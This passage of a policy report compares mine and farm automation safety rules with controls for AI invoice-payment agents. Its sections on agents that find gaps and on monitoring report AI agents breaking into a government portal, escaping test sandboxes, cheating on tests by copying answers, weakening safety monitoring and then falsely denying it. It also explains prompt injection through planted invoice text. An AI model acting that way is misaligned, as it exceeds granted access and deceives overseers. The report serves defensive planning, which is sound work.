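A regulator could ask the invoice company for the same kind of plan before its 200 agents start paying suppliers at night. The plan would be specific to those agents and the company's accounts. Most of the headings from a mine's plan would need little change.

| In a mine's plan | In the invoice company's plan |
|---|---|
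| Make-up and limits of the system | The model and its version, the agents' instructions and tools, and known weaknesses, such as failing to spot a forged letter about new bank details |
| Driverless and crewed areas | The accounts and records the agents may use, and those only staff may change |
| Mixing with crewed vehicles | How staff and agents avoid paying the same invoice twice |
| Failing safely | What happens to a half-finished payment if the bank's system goes down |
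| Managing changes | Who may alter the instructions or the model, and who tests the result |
| Training | What the manager on call must know before taking a shift |
| Investigating failures | Which records the company keeps, and who examines them |

The order of precautions also applies well to the agents. The company could avoid one serious danger by never letting agents pay a supplier whose bank details have just changed. It could separate the agents from most of its money by giving them an account that holds only enough for that night's invoices. It could let only named staff add new suppliers. Finally, it could slow the agents down by holding each payment for a few hours so that somebody can cancel it.

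After testing on copies of old invoices, the company might begin with two agents, which would make 480 payments in an eight-hour night. A clerk spending ten seconds on each payment would need only 80 minutes the next morning to check them all. The company should check every payment at this stage, because doing so will be impossible once all 200 agents are running.

The rule about key posts is also worth borrowing. If the company has no qualified person on call for the night, the agents should not run, however good the plan looked when written.

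### What the company does not control

A mine controls most of what is in its plan, but the invoice company probably doesn't control the model. If the developer replaces the model with a new version, the company's plan becomes out of date, and the company may not find out until that day. The company can't give a regulator 45 days' notice of the change unless the developer gives it even more warning or lets it keep using the old version.

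The developer is also a poor fit for the role of system builder, because it may have many thousands of customers and can't join a risk assessment at each one. The farm code's distributor is a closer match. A software firm that sells invoice agents to accounts departments could learn how each customer pays its bills and pass on the developer's warnings. But the firm may know little more than the customer about why the model makes mistakes.

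In this example, outside websites are like public roads. The agents have to use the bank's system and perhaps suppliers' portals, and the company can't redesign either. If the company followed the farm code, a person would have to take control whenever an agent left the company's own systems. That would happen with every payment, which would defeat the purpose of running the agents unattended.

Other companies' agents are harder still to plan for. Fortescue, an Australian iron ore company, told Australia's Mining Monthly that only specially fitted vehicles and trained people may enter its driverless areas. A supplier's billing agent has no such equipment or training, and the invoice company can't see its instructions. The company could accept invoices only from registered suppliers through its own portal, much as a mine puts a gate on a road. This would keep out unregistered senders, but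 a registered supplier's agent could still submit a thousand wrong invoices.

The number of plans would be a problem for the regulator too. Treating silence as acknowledgement would prevent the approval backlog that California's growers feared, but a regulator with thousands of notices could let a dangerous plan through because nobody had time to read it. Many of the notices would also describe the same few models, and someone reading them one at a time could easily miss that a single fault would affect them all. It would be better for the developer to file the information about the model once, and for each deployer to file only what is specific to its own systems.

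## Setting the operating zone

A mine has to state in its plan where its driverless trucks will run. Its staff then have to turn that statement into boundaries that a truck's computer can follow and people on the ground can see. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) takes its definition of an operating zone from ISO 17757, the international standard for driverless mining machines: a "designated area in which machines are authorised to operate in autonomous mode".

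People still enter the zone to inspect the ground, repair trucks, grade the roads and change shifts on crewed machines. Under the guideline, mines should assume that an unplanned encounter between a machine and a person could kill that person, or several people if a group is there.

### How a mine builds a zone

Surveyors first measure the roads, pit edges, loading areas and dumps, and the mine loads their measurements into the map that the trucks use. The Department of Mines and Petroleum recommends checking this data, because a truck may enter the wrong area if staff forget to update a survey plan. In the software, the edge of the zone is a geofence, a boundary that a machine must not cross. Drivers can't see a geofence, so the mine also needs signs and a barrier along the same line.

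Inside the geofence, planners draw the lanes that trucks may use. A truck brakes if part of its body crosses the edge of its lane.

The control system also reserves a path ahead of each truck, called its permission line. The idea is older than the commercial fleets. The patent *Permission system for controlling interaction between autonomous vehicles in mining operation* (Burns and Parfenov, 2004) describes dividing a mine into "permission zones" where trucks can move freely under set conditions while a supervisory system controls the traffic.

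Crewed vehicles carry equipment that reports their position, and the system surrounds each one with a boundary that driverless trucks must stay out of. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* calls this boundary a "safety bubble". In December 2014 a light vehicle's bubble crossed the lane of an empty truck at a Y-shaped junction. The truck braked hard, and the two stopped about four metres apart, according to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues. The driver had been looking at the screen between the front seats that shows where the trucks are.

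The bubble protects a vehicle only while its equipment is transmitting. In October 2018 a worker restarted a driverless truck that had stopped on a ramp and drove it by hand into the path of another. The restarted truck was not yet broadcasting its position properly, and the other couldn't stop in time.

Some areas need a boundary that staff can open and close during a shift. When people are working in an active mining area, someone in a light vehicle can lock the area in the software to keep driverless trucks out. The University of York's *Controlling interactions with other systems* describes similar controls at a quarry. A server let only one driverless vehicle into a loading or unloading point at a time. Other geofences moved as hazards developed, keeping other machines out of an area and directing those already inside to leave.

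The mine also controls who comes in. Drivers ask the control room for access, and staff may have to escort a vehicle that lacks the tracking equipment.

### Zones on farms

A farmer usually decides alone where an autonomous tractor may go. According to BSI, the British standards body, the international standard ISO 18497-3 sets out design principles for systems that prevent "unintended excursions" beyond the boundary of this operating zone. The standard also gives guidance on what manufacturers should tell farmers about safe working practices and remaining risks.

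The standard does not cover where the zone's boundary runs or whether it is a physical barrier or a line in software. A tractor could therefore meet the standard and still drive over a footpath that the farmer forgot to exclude.

This division is reasonable, but it means a certificate for the tractor is no evidence that the boundary is in the right place. On most farms, probably only the farmer checks the boundary.

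The standard also doesn't cover machines built before it was published. On one reading of its scope, it also excludes kits that make older tractors driverless. That would be a serious omission, because a kit is the cheapest way for many farmers to start using driverless machines.

### Working out the buffer

A truck can't stop dead at a boundary, so it needs a buffer, a stretch of clear ground in which to stop before it reaches anyone. The shortest safe buffer is the distance the truck travels between the moment a hazard appears and the moment it stops:

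distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

The first part is how far the truck travels while the sensors detect the hazard and the computer responds, before the brakes begin to act. The second part is how far it travels while slowing down. Speed is in metres per second, delay is in seconds, and braking, the speed the truck loses each second, is in metres per second squared.

At 40 km/h a truck covers about 11 metres a second. If its brakes take one second to act and then slow it at 2 m/s², it travels 11 metres before braking and 31 metres while braking, about 42 metres in all. If a wet road halves the braking to 1 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 62 metres and the total rises to about 73.

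| Speed | Buffer with braking of 2 m/s² | Buffer with braking of 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 13 m | 21 m |
| 40 km/h | 42 m | 73 m |
| 60 km/h | 86 m | 156 m |

The delay and braking figures are assumptions to show the arithmetic. A mine operator would need to measure both for its own trucks, loaded and empty, on its own slopes.

Speed affects the buffer most because braking distance increases with the square of speed. On the wet road, slowing from 40 to 20 km/h shortens the buffer by 52 metres, while eliminating the delay at 40 km/h would shorten it by only 11 metres.

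These distances are minimums. The mine should add a margin for errors in the truck's measured position. If a crewed vehicle is coming the other way, the mine should also add that vehicle's stopping distance, and its driver will probably take longer than a second to react.

Such allowances can be large. *Improving underground mobile mechanised mining productivity with safety in mind* (2026), hosted by the mining technology company Maptek, models crewed trucks underground. At 20 km/h, those trucks need to detect a hazard at least 80 metres away so that the driver has time to recognise it, react and brake, with a safety margin. Many older systems detect hazards only up to 50 metres away. In data from a medium-sized mine, more than 40% of trips by empty trucks were too fast for that range.

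The formula also assumes that the truck slows in a straight line. In February 2016 a driverless truck lost its grip on a road that a water truck had recently wetted. It slid to a halt about four metres outside its lane, so a buffer in front would not have been enough. Researchers still disagree about how wide roads for driverless trucks should be, according to *Mine Planning Adaptations for the Integration of Autonomous Haulage Systems*. A truck that keeps precisely to its lane may need less road on a normal day, but a narrower road leaves less room for a slide.

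### How mine zones have failed

On August 16, 2014, during a night shift at the Jimblebar mine, a controller sent a driverless truck round a loop to position it under an excavator's bucket. The loop began with a right turn. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the turn existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground or told drivers what it was for. The driver of an oncoming water cart realised too late that the truck would turn, tried to get out of the way, and suffered minor injuries when the two vehicles collided.

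The truck detected the water cart, but at about 40 km/h it couldn't stop in time. The water cart had a screen that showed the truck's path, but this didn't prevent the collision either. WorkSafe WA found that the mine had inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system. The obvious remedy is to prevent the control room from opening a new road until somebody on the ground confirms that the signs are up. The Department of Mines and Petroleum listed the same problem among the risks in its code the following year.

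In May 2018 the mismatch was the other way round. Cones on the ground marked the edge of an area where people were operating a drill, but somebody had just updated the software boundary incorrectly while making room for a driverless drill to move to a new position. The driverless drill crossed the cones and approached the crewed one from behind. The geofence didn't stop it because it was still inside the software boundary. Workers nearby saw it and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 metres from the crewed drill.

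Both cases support comparing the map with the ground after every change. Someone who checked only the software would have found nothing wrong with the new turn at Jimblebar. The error in the drill's boundary would not have shown up in a check of the cones alone.

A lock keeps driverless trucks out of a work area only if somebody remembers to set it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote research on driverless trucks that drove into active mining areas because people in light vehicles had forgotten to lock the areas or had not engaged the button properly. Controllers could also override a truck that had failed to tip its load, and some trucks tipped against a red light as a result. Keeping a work area closed until somebody opens it to trucks would be safer. If somebody forgot to open it, the mine would lose some production, but nobody would be put in danger.

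Crewed vehicles also enter a truck's path by mistake. One night in June 2019, the driver of a water cart couldn't see an intersection properly because a lighting tower was shining at the windscreen. The driver checked the map display, misread the truck's position and stopped three metres from it. In January 2018, a light vehicle failed to give way and passed within 10 metres of a truck that was braking to avoid it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that this driver saw the truck and trusted it to stop. Relying on a truck to stop would be dangerous on a wet road.

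Rain caused the second collision at Jimblebar, on March 16, 2019. An empty driverless truck slid out of its lane into the path of a loaded one. Mining Technology reported that the loaded truck was travelling at 27 km/h and the empty one at 14 km/h. Neither speed was high, but with braking of 1 m/s² the loaded truck would need about 36 metres to stop. Nobody was hurt because neither truck had anyone aboard.

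The state's director of mine safety said that BHP, which owns the mine, had not limited the trucks' speed when it rained unexpectedly. His department ordered improvements. The state's code was little help, since its only advice on heavy rain was a general remark about suspending work in bad weather. Guidance on roads has since become more detailed, and WorkSafe WA's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, last updated in August 2026, covers the design and maintenance of haul roads. But a mine also needs a way to slow every truck as soon as the road gets wet, whether from rain or from the mine's own water carts.

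### A zone for the invoice agents

A software agent's operating zone is the set of systems it can reach and the actions it may take in each. The invoice company could set its agent's zone with four kinds of control.

- A separate test environment, with copies of old invoices and no connection to the bank, does the job of a mine's commissioning area.
- A list of allowed systems works like a geofence. The agents' computers can connect to the invoice inbox, the purchase and supplier records, and the bank, while network equipment blocks everything else.
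- Limited credentials determine what an agent can do once it connects. A credential is a login or digital key with certain permissions attached. The agents' login could let them read suppliers' bank details but not change them, and pay existing suppliers but not add new ones.
- Spending caps limit how much money can leave.

All of these should work from outside the agents. If the company only instructs the agents not to pay new suppliers, it is relying on 200 copies of the same model to obey every time. If the bank rejects payments to anyone not on an approved list, the agents' behaviour matters much less.

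A spending cap needs a buffer, just as a truck does. Suppose the agents make 100 payments a minute, averaging $500 each, and the software adds up the night's payments once a minute. After the agents reach the cap, $50,000 could leave before the software detects this. If the bank needs two more minutes to stop accepting payments, another $100,000 could leave. To be sure of stopping at a given total, the company would have to set the cap $150,000 below it.

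A cap on the night's total is weak protection by itself. The agents' legitimate payments, at $500 each, come to $24 million a night, so the cap has to be at least that high. On a night when few payments are due, a thief could take a great deal without reaching it. A cap for each supplier, equal to what the company owes that supplier, is much tighter.

The mines' mistakes have close equivalents in an accounts office. Staff may agree to stop paying a supplier during a dispute, but if nobody updates the payment system, the agents will pay the supplier that night. This is the same problem as at Jimblebar in 2014, except that the change is made in the office and not in the software.

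An administrator may also give the agents access to the wrong folder, much as somebody gave the drill the wrong boundary. OpenAI has disclosed this kind of mistake. While outside evaluators were testing its models' hacking skills, an incorrect setting in the test environment let the models reach the public internet.

A clerk correcting a supplier's bank details may forget to lock the record against the agents. The software can prevent this by locking a record whenever a clerk opens it.

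### Agents that find a gap

Every mine failure above came from a wrong boundary, a person's mistake or a vehicle that couldn't stop. A truck's control system chooses only among the roads on its map, so the truck waits when none is open. An AI agent chooses its own next step, and if the intended method fails, it may take a step that nobody meant to allow.

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian government health agency. It then broke into another agency's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages released to Australia's parliament. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had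 seen patient-level records or personal information. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the prime minister criticised the company's response.

Nobody had asked this agent to break into anything, which makes the case more worrying than one from a hacking test. A month later the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, drew attention to an incident that did involve such a test. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, and the models got into Hugging Face, an online library that AI researchers use. Agents with a hacking task might be expected to take such shortcuts.

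Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also cheated on tests that had nothing to do with hacking. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the behaviour of AI agents, thought the cheating pointed to a deeper problem. In another incident, agents escaped from their test environment through a flaw in the computer that was supposed to confine them.

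Training may be part of the cause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described a training run in which the agents' proper tools were sometimes missing or broken. The agents increasingly learned to probe their surroundings for another way to finish, and some were rewarded when it worked. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program obtained the original, copied the answer and earned the reward for completing the task. No equivalent process teaches a haul truck to leave its lane to reach the crusher.

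There were other such cases. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by September 26, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The company's first reports under its new disclosure policy covered six more incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it published four more, rating two of them critical, but it had taken months to discover them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The Jerusalem Post mentioned similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta.

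The invoice company's own agents may be less likely to do this, because the agent in the Medicare case was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of test and training runs, so the chance of a break-in on any one run may be very small. But a company that leaves 200 agents running every night still has to plan for rare events, and it can't be sure that the public version of a model won't break in too.

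It also has to notice when one happens. A mine's control room follows every truck's position, so a truck outside its zone is hard to miss. Under the law in 2015, a mine had to report a malfunction that took a machine out of its area. The Medicare breach happened on June 19, but Information Age reported that OpenAI did not email the agency responsible until September 10, nearly 12 weeks later. The agency's staff then took about a day and a half to see the email.

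Companies could catch some escapes earlier by watching for refused connections. OpenAI's agent failed to get into one agency before it got into the next, and an alarm after the first attempt might have prevented the second. If an invoice agent tries to open the payroll system, somebody should find out why, even if the attempt fails.

### Text that redirects an agent

An outsider can also change what an agent does by planting instructions in the documents it reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. A language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text and can mistake one for the other, so the agent may follow a sentence that a fraudster hides in an invoice.

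A rock on a haul road can make a truck stop, but it can't give it a new destination. The closest equivalent in a mine is a false GPS signal, one of the threats listed in *Mine Planning Adaptations for the Integration of Autonomous Haulage Systems*. An attacker would need the right equipment within radio range of the trucks to send one, but would need only an email address to reach the invoice agents.

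Narrow credentials limit the damage an agent can do, whatever makes it misbehave. Suppose a forged invoice leads an agent to try to pay a thief. The payment fails because the thief is not on the bank's list of approved payees and the agent's login can't add anyone to it. The agent could still pay a genuine supplier twice or pay the wrong one, but the company knows who those suppliers are and can usually ask for the money back.

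This reply is strong for the systems that the agents are supposed to use, but weaker for everything else. OpenAI's agent had no login for the Medicare portal's non-public files and got them anyway, so narrower credentials would not have stopped it. A list of allowed systems might have, because an agent that can't connect to a portal can't exploit its weaknesses. But the agents that escaped from their test environment got past that kind of barrier. The company should therefore ask the bank to use its own computers to enforce the approved list and the caps, so that an agent that got past the company's controls would still have to get past the bank's.

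Narrow credentials also make the agents less useful. An agent that can't add a supplier has to leave every new supplier's invoice for a clerk, and clerks who find a pile of them each morning will want the agents to have wider access. The NSW Resources Regulator similarly warned mines that using driverless machines for more and more jobs without reassessing the risks weakens existing controls. A regulator could write the agents' systems, permissions and caps into the approval, so the company would have to give notice before widening any of them. It could also require a test that no mine has needed for its trucks, in which the company hires somebody to try to get the agents out of their zone before the first payment.

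## Setting how many machines one person may supervise

Even inside a well-drawn operating zone, a driverless machine sometimes stops and waits for a person to decide what it does next. The supervision ratio is the number of machines that one person oversees at a time. A regulator might want to set a limit on this ratio in a licence, because an inspector can check it by counting people and machines. Companies have a reason to raise the ratio, because fewer supervisors cost less.

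### The ratios in use

Rio Tinto's driverless trucks work in the iron ore mines of the Pilbara, but their controllers sit in Perth, about 1,500 km away. According to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*, there is about one controller for every 25 trucks. The company had more than 360 driverless trucks at the time, so it would need about 15 controllers on duty.

*From truck driver to systems engineer* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2023) reports the same ratio at a Western Australian mine, although one worker there spoke of a single person in charge of 30 trucks. Each controller worked with a "builder", who kept the digital map of roads and dumps up to date, and technicians drove out to recover trucks that had stopped. Counting the builder halves the ratio to about 12 trucks per person. A legal limit would therefore have to define who counts as a supervisor, or a company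 could meet it by changing job titles.

One person can supervise far fewer machines when the machines need more help. With some semi-autonomous bulldozers in coal mines, an operator makes the first push by remote control and the machine then repeats it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe one operator supervising up to four of these bulldozers, after training that began with two. Underground loaders need a person to fill each bucket remotely before they drive off and tip it by themselves. At the Northparkes mine in Australia, the crews chose how many loaders each person would run. One person could run four, but the crews found this too tiring and settled on three.

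The GUSS orchard sprayers, at up to eight per person, fall in between. *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors* (Hampton, 2025) reports that they move at about two miles an hour, shut off if a bumper touches something, and pause when the supervisor's safety vest comes within 30 feet. Their low speed gives the supervisor more time to react, since a sprayer covers about 54 metres in a minute, while a haul truck at 40 km/h covers nearly 670. But eight is the manufacturer's own figure for what one person can manage, not a tested safety limit.

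| Machine | Machines per person | Who chose the number |
|---|---|---|
| Haul trucks | About 25 | The mining company |
| Semi-autonomous dozers | Up to 4 | The mining company |
| Underground loaders at Northparkes | 3 | The crews |
| GUSS orchard sprayers | Up to 8 | The manufacturer |
| Driverless taxis in China | Up to 3 | The transport ministry |

Only the taxi figure comes from a government. The Australian and Californian rules for mines and farms do not appear to set a ratio, and neither does the EU's machinery regulation, although it will require a way of supervising driverless mobile machines. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) call for at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis, and the city government must approve any use of remote officers. A taxi in city traffic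 is harder to supervise than a truck on a private road, so three would be a poor number to copy for a mine. The guidelines are only a trial version, but they show that a regulator can choose a number.

### What controllers say about the work

Researchers have learned about workload mostly by interviewing controllers and sitting with them. Pascoe's doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), compared the causes of incidents at one mine with the experiences of people who worked there. For a later article, Pascoe and colleagues conducted interviews between January 2018 and February 2019 with 25 of the about 450 people who worked with driverless trucks at a single mine. The interviewees were controllers, builders, technicians, supervisors and machine operators.

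The work came in bursts. One person described "four hours flat out and then nothing". A truck that stops for an obstacle stays there until somebody clears it, and the trucks behind it wait too. A small problem therefore grows if the controller is busy elsewhere. When the radio network fails, many trucks can stop at once. People usually stayed in these jobs for two to three years, and one participant worried about them burning out and making mistakes.

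For *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms*, Chirgwin (2021) observed seven control rooms at four mining companies in Australia over six years, talked informally with more than 100 people in the industry, and worked as a controller herself for five months. Some controllers went six hours without a break, even to use the toilet, and some went a whole 12-hour shift. Several fell asleep at their desks. Often nobody was available to take over, so controllers who took a break left their work to colleagues who already had plenty of their own.

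Chirgwin also found that controllers were responsible for 52 tasks, three times as many as anyone in the next busiest role. At one company, the overload became clearer as more driverless trucks arrived, and managers moved some tasks to the new builder role. Several controllers had expected automation to make their work easier but found that it became harder.

Her account is vivid but has limits. She had a long personal connection with the job, which she acknowledged could bias her findings. Some of the control rooms also directed trucks with drivers, and those controllers complained of heavy workloads too, so automation can't be responsible for all the missed breaks. A shortage of trained controllers probably explains many of them. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe how the shortage overloads the remaining controllers, some of whom burn out and leave, which worsens the shortage.

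For a later case study, *The Future of Skills in Mining Automation Control Rooms*, Chirgwin (2022) observed and interviewed ten controllers in a control room with 100 driverless trucks. The ten may not all have been on duty together, so the study doesn't show that each supervised ten trucks. She listed vigilance, mental workload and trust in the system among the main problems.

Newer research suggests that the right number also depends on the person. Codoceo-Contreras, Hassall and Lynas studied automated mining in Australia and Chile for a 2026 conference paper, *Assessing Situation Awareness In Automated Mining Systems To Improve Safety And Productivity*. At an underground mine, they interviewed ten people, including five control room operators, and watched the work for three days. Some operators ran one loader and others ran up to three. One operator thought working in the control room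 took about as much mental effort as driving a loader, but another found it harder because it was difficult to concentrate after watching screens for a long time.

None of these researchers counted errors in the same control room at different numbers of trucks per controller. Their work is good evidence that controllers are often overloaded, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether 20 trucks per person would be safe or 30 would be dangerous. The companies' figures are best read as the ratios they have found workable.

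### A dozer nobody was watching

The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes an accident that happened while the supervisor had fewer machines than the system allowed. On May 27, 2019, a trainee at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales was supervising three semi-autonomous dozers from a trailer, with an experienced operator instructing. A fourth dozer was in for maintenance.

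One of the dozers stopped pushing, so the trainee selected it on the screen and began looking for the fault. About 50 metres away, another dozer was reversing to start its next push when an excavator with an operator aboard moved into its path. The dozer hit the excavator, shoved it about 1.5 metres sideways, and kept driving into it to reach its programmed position. It stopped 14 seconds after the first contact, when its control system detected that the tracks were slipping. The operator was not hurt but couldn't get through on the radio until the dozer had stopped.

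The trainee's main screen showed four camera views from the selected dozer. A small side panel showed two views from each of the other dozers, including the one that was about to hit the excavator. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues find it entirely understandable that the supervisor missed this, because people are very bad at watching for rare events.

To guard against inattention, a dozer would not continue after 12 passes without any action by the operator until the operator reconnected to it. This prevents an operator from forgetting a machine for a whole shift, but it doesn't protect against hazards that appear between checks.

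Fewer machines per supervisor might have helped, though much else went wrong. The bank of earth that should have separated the machines was missing at that spot. The excavator's tracking unit was broken, so neither the dozers nor the trainee could locate the excavator. The excavator's operator believed that all the dozers were working further south. The mine had also increased its fleet of these dozers from one in 2015 to four in 2018 without considering in its risk assessment whether more machines needed more precautions.

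The mine fitted the excavator with a system that stops any of these dozers that comes within 20 metres of it, and workers entering the area now carry a device that can stop all the dozers. The mine did not set a new ratio of machines to supervisors. This was sensible, because the stopping systems protect people even when the supervisor is looking at the wrong screen.

### Working out the workload

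A company can estimate how busy a supervisor will be before choosing a ratio:

share of time busy = machines × interventions per hour × hours per intervention

Suppose each truck needs help once an hour and each intervention takes two minutes. A controller with 25 trucks is then busy 83% of the time. With 30 trucks, the controller is busy 100% of the time and cannot catch up after a delay, so the queue of waiting trucks grows.

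Waiting becomes a problem well before that point. In the simplest model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average wait before the controller gets to a truck is:

average wait = time per intervention × share busy ÷ (1 − share busy)

| Trucks | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 25 | 83% | 10 minutes |
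| 28 | 93% | 28 minutes |
| 30 | 100% | Keeps growing |

Going from 15 trucks to 25 adds two-thirds to the work but makes the wait five times as long. The model doesn't account for the fact that a truck already waiting can't make another request, which raises its estimate of the wait. It also assumes that requests arrive independently, which lowers the estimate, because the mine workers described requests arriving together.

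The intervention rate and the two minutes are assumptions, but a mine could measure both from its own records. It should also count the time controllers spend on radio calls, reports and requests to enter the site. A ratio based on these measurements would be much better than one borrowed from another mine, because a mine with rough roads and patchy radio coverage will have more stopped trucks and should assign fewer trucks to each controller.

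A supervisor's average workload also doesn't show how long recovery would take if many machines stopped at once. Suppose better software reduces the help each truck needs to two minutes every four hours. One controller could then supervise 100 trucks and be busy 83% of the time. But if the radio network fails and every truck needs two minutes of attention, a controller with 25 trucks can recover them all in 50 minutes, while one with 100 trucks needs more than three hours. A regulator should therefore ask how long it would take to recover every machine after such a failure, as well as how busy the supervisor is on a normal day.

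### Staffing the invoice agents

The invoice company can use the same formula. An agent escalates when it stops work on an invoice and asks a person to decide, perhaps because the amount doesn't match the order. Suppose each of the 200 agents escalates once every two hours, and each escalation takes three minutes. The 100 escalations an hour would take 300 minutes of work, enough to keep five people constantly busy. Seven people would be busy about 71% of the time. Each would supervise about 29 agents, which is close to the ratio for haul trucks.

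The one manager on call at home could handle at most 20 escalations an hour, which is enough for 40 agents only if the manager does not sleep.

If each of the seven people handles only their own 29 agents, the average wait is about seven and a half minutes. If whoever is free takes the next escalation, the average wait falls to about half a minute, because nobody sits idle while a colleague has a queue. Some crews at Northparkes shared their loaders in a similar way. The drawback of sharing is that nobody gets to know a particular agent's recent history, so the screen has to show it clearly.

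Agents are easier to supervise than trucks in one respect, because a stopped truck blocks the road, while an unanswered question about an invoice usually delays only that payment. The company could leave the night's 800 escalations for the morning, when they would take 40 hours of staff time, or one day's work for five clerks. The people on duty overnight could then concentrate on problems that are spreading.

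A shared cause can make many agents ask for help at the same time. If the bank changes a form and all 200 agents escalate at once, seven people need about 86 minutes to answer them. A mine has the same problem when its network fails, but its trucks stop, whereas agents that set one invoice aside may keep paying others.

The night staff may also lack information that their colleagues have. A mine controller can't see that a road is wet and relies on people in the pit to report it. Someone supervising payments at 3am may not know that the purchasing department is in a dispute with a supplier, and the people who do know are asleep.

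### Why counting agents is not enough

A mine has to buy a new truck, wait for delivery and test it, which gives it time to hire another controller. A company can start 200 more software agents in seconds, and some agents can start others. Wilpinjong's risk assessment failed to keep up with three extra dozers in three years, so a company is unlikely to reconsider its staffing every time somebody adds agents. The payment software should enforce the ratio by counting the supervisors who are signed in and running no more than 29 agents for each. If a supervisor took a break without cover, 29 agents would pause, which would give the company a good reason to provide cover.

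Even then, an agent is a poor unit to count. With seven supervisors on duty, the invoice company could replace its 200 agents with 20 that each work ten times as fast. Each supervisor would have only about three agents, but the company would still make 100 payments a minute, or about 860 an hour per supervisor. A mine can't get round a limit this way, because it can't make a haul truck drive ten times faster. A licence for agents should therefore limit the number and value of payments per supervisor.

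The formula also counts only the problems that somebody notices. At Wilpinjong, the dozer that hit the excavator had sent no request for help. Its control system registered a normal reverse, and the trainee had turned away from it to deal with another dozer that did need attention. Similarly, when an agent pays a forged invoice, the invoice looks genuine, the payment goes through, and no escalation reaches a supervisor. At one escalation per agent every two hours, the agents would refer only one payment in 60 to a person. If the company set them to escalate less often, the supervisors would look less busy, but more bad payments would go unnoticed.

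### When people approve by habit

One answer is to require a person to approve every payment. If each approval took ten seconds, 6,000 payments an hour would fully occupy 17 people. With the same slack as before, the company would need 24 people, or one for about every eight agents. At that ratio, it might well decide the agents weren't worth having.

The approvals might not provide much protection either. A reviewer who has approved 300 correct payments in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. Something similar happened at Northparkes, where loader operators had to acknowledge every fault message, including many that mattered only to engineers. They got used to clicking the messages away, and at least once an operator failed to react to a critical one. The mine responded by cutting the number of alarms.

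The invoice company could do the same by asking for approval only where a mistake would be expensive or hard to reverse, such as a large payment or the first payment to new bank details. A reviewer with 20 such payments an hour can spend three minutes on each, which is long enough to open the order and compare the documents. A forced check like the dozers' would be less useful. If each agent had to stop for a person after 12 payments, the 200 agents would need 500 checks an hour, and reviewers would probably approve most of them with a single click.

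The company should also measure whether its reviewers are paying attention. It could plant forged invoices among the real ones, with the bank set to block the payments, and count how many the reviewers reject. If they approve half of the forgeries, the company has a serious problem that no staffing ratio would reveal. A regulator could ask for this figure alongside the number of staff, since it measures how well they catch bad invoices.

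### Using AI to watch the agents

A company that can't afford 24 reviewers may use another AI model as a monitor, which reads what each agent does and flags anything suspicious for a person. The monitor can check all 48,000 payments in a night without a break, and it checks the last as thoroughly as the first.

But a monitor also creates work for people. Suppose ten of the night's payments are fraudulent, and the monitor flags nine of them along with 1% of the legitimate ones. Checking the resulting 489 or so flags at three minutes each takes 24 hours of staff time, or three people for the whole night. That is far fewer than 24 reviewers, but only about one flag in 54 is a real fraud, so the staff could easily go back to clicking through. Reducing false alarms would help them more than finding the tenth fraud.

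A monitor may also share the agents' weaknesses. If it runs on the same model, a forged invoice that gets past an agent may well get past the monitor too. Hidden instructions in an invoice could redirect both. A different model is safer, and so are simple checks that don't use a language model, such as comparing the invoice's bank details with last month's.

The agents may also interfere with the monitor. ABC News reported that in October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. The company thought the cause might be harmless persistence with a task but had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the cause, an agent's assurance is very weak evidence that the monitor is working.

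The invoice agents' logins should therefore not let them change the monitor, its settings or its records. A person should test the monitor during the night by submitting a forged invoice and checking that the monitor flags it. If the monitor goes silent, the agents should stop making payments, much as a driverless truck stops when it loses contact with the control room.

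## Making it stop, and restarting it safely

A driverless haul truck that loses contact with the control room stops by itself, whether or not a controller notices. This is one of several overlapping ways to stop a machine, so one can work when another fails. Restarting has had less attention, though some of the most alarming incidents with driverless trucks happened when a stopped truck began to move again.

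### Four ways to stop a machine

Obstacle braking usually acts first, but it doesn't always work. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a truck that braked for a water cart in March 2016, locked its wheels and hit the cart anyway. In October 2018 a driverless drill ran into a parked light vehicle, and the published summary doesn't explain why the drill's sensors didn't prevent the collision.

Hard braking can also be the wrong response. In July 2017 an empty truck was descending a wet ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost their grip. It had slowed to 9 km/h by the time it left its programmed path. Leaving the path triggered emergency braking, and the truck slid into the bank of earth beside the road. Engineers concluded that the truck had operated as designed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues doubt that emergency braking is the best response to a slide.

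A bumper switch cuts power when the machine touches something. This suits a GUSS orchard sprayer moving at two miles an hour, but a haul truck at 40 km/h would need more than 40 metres to stop after contact.

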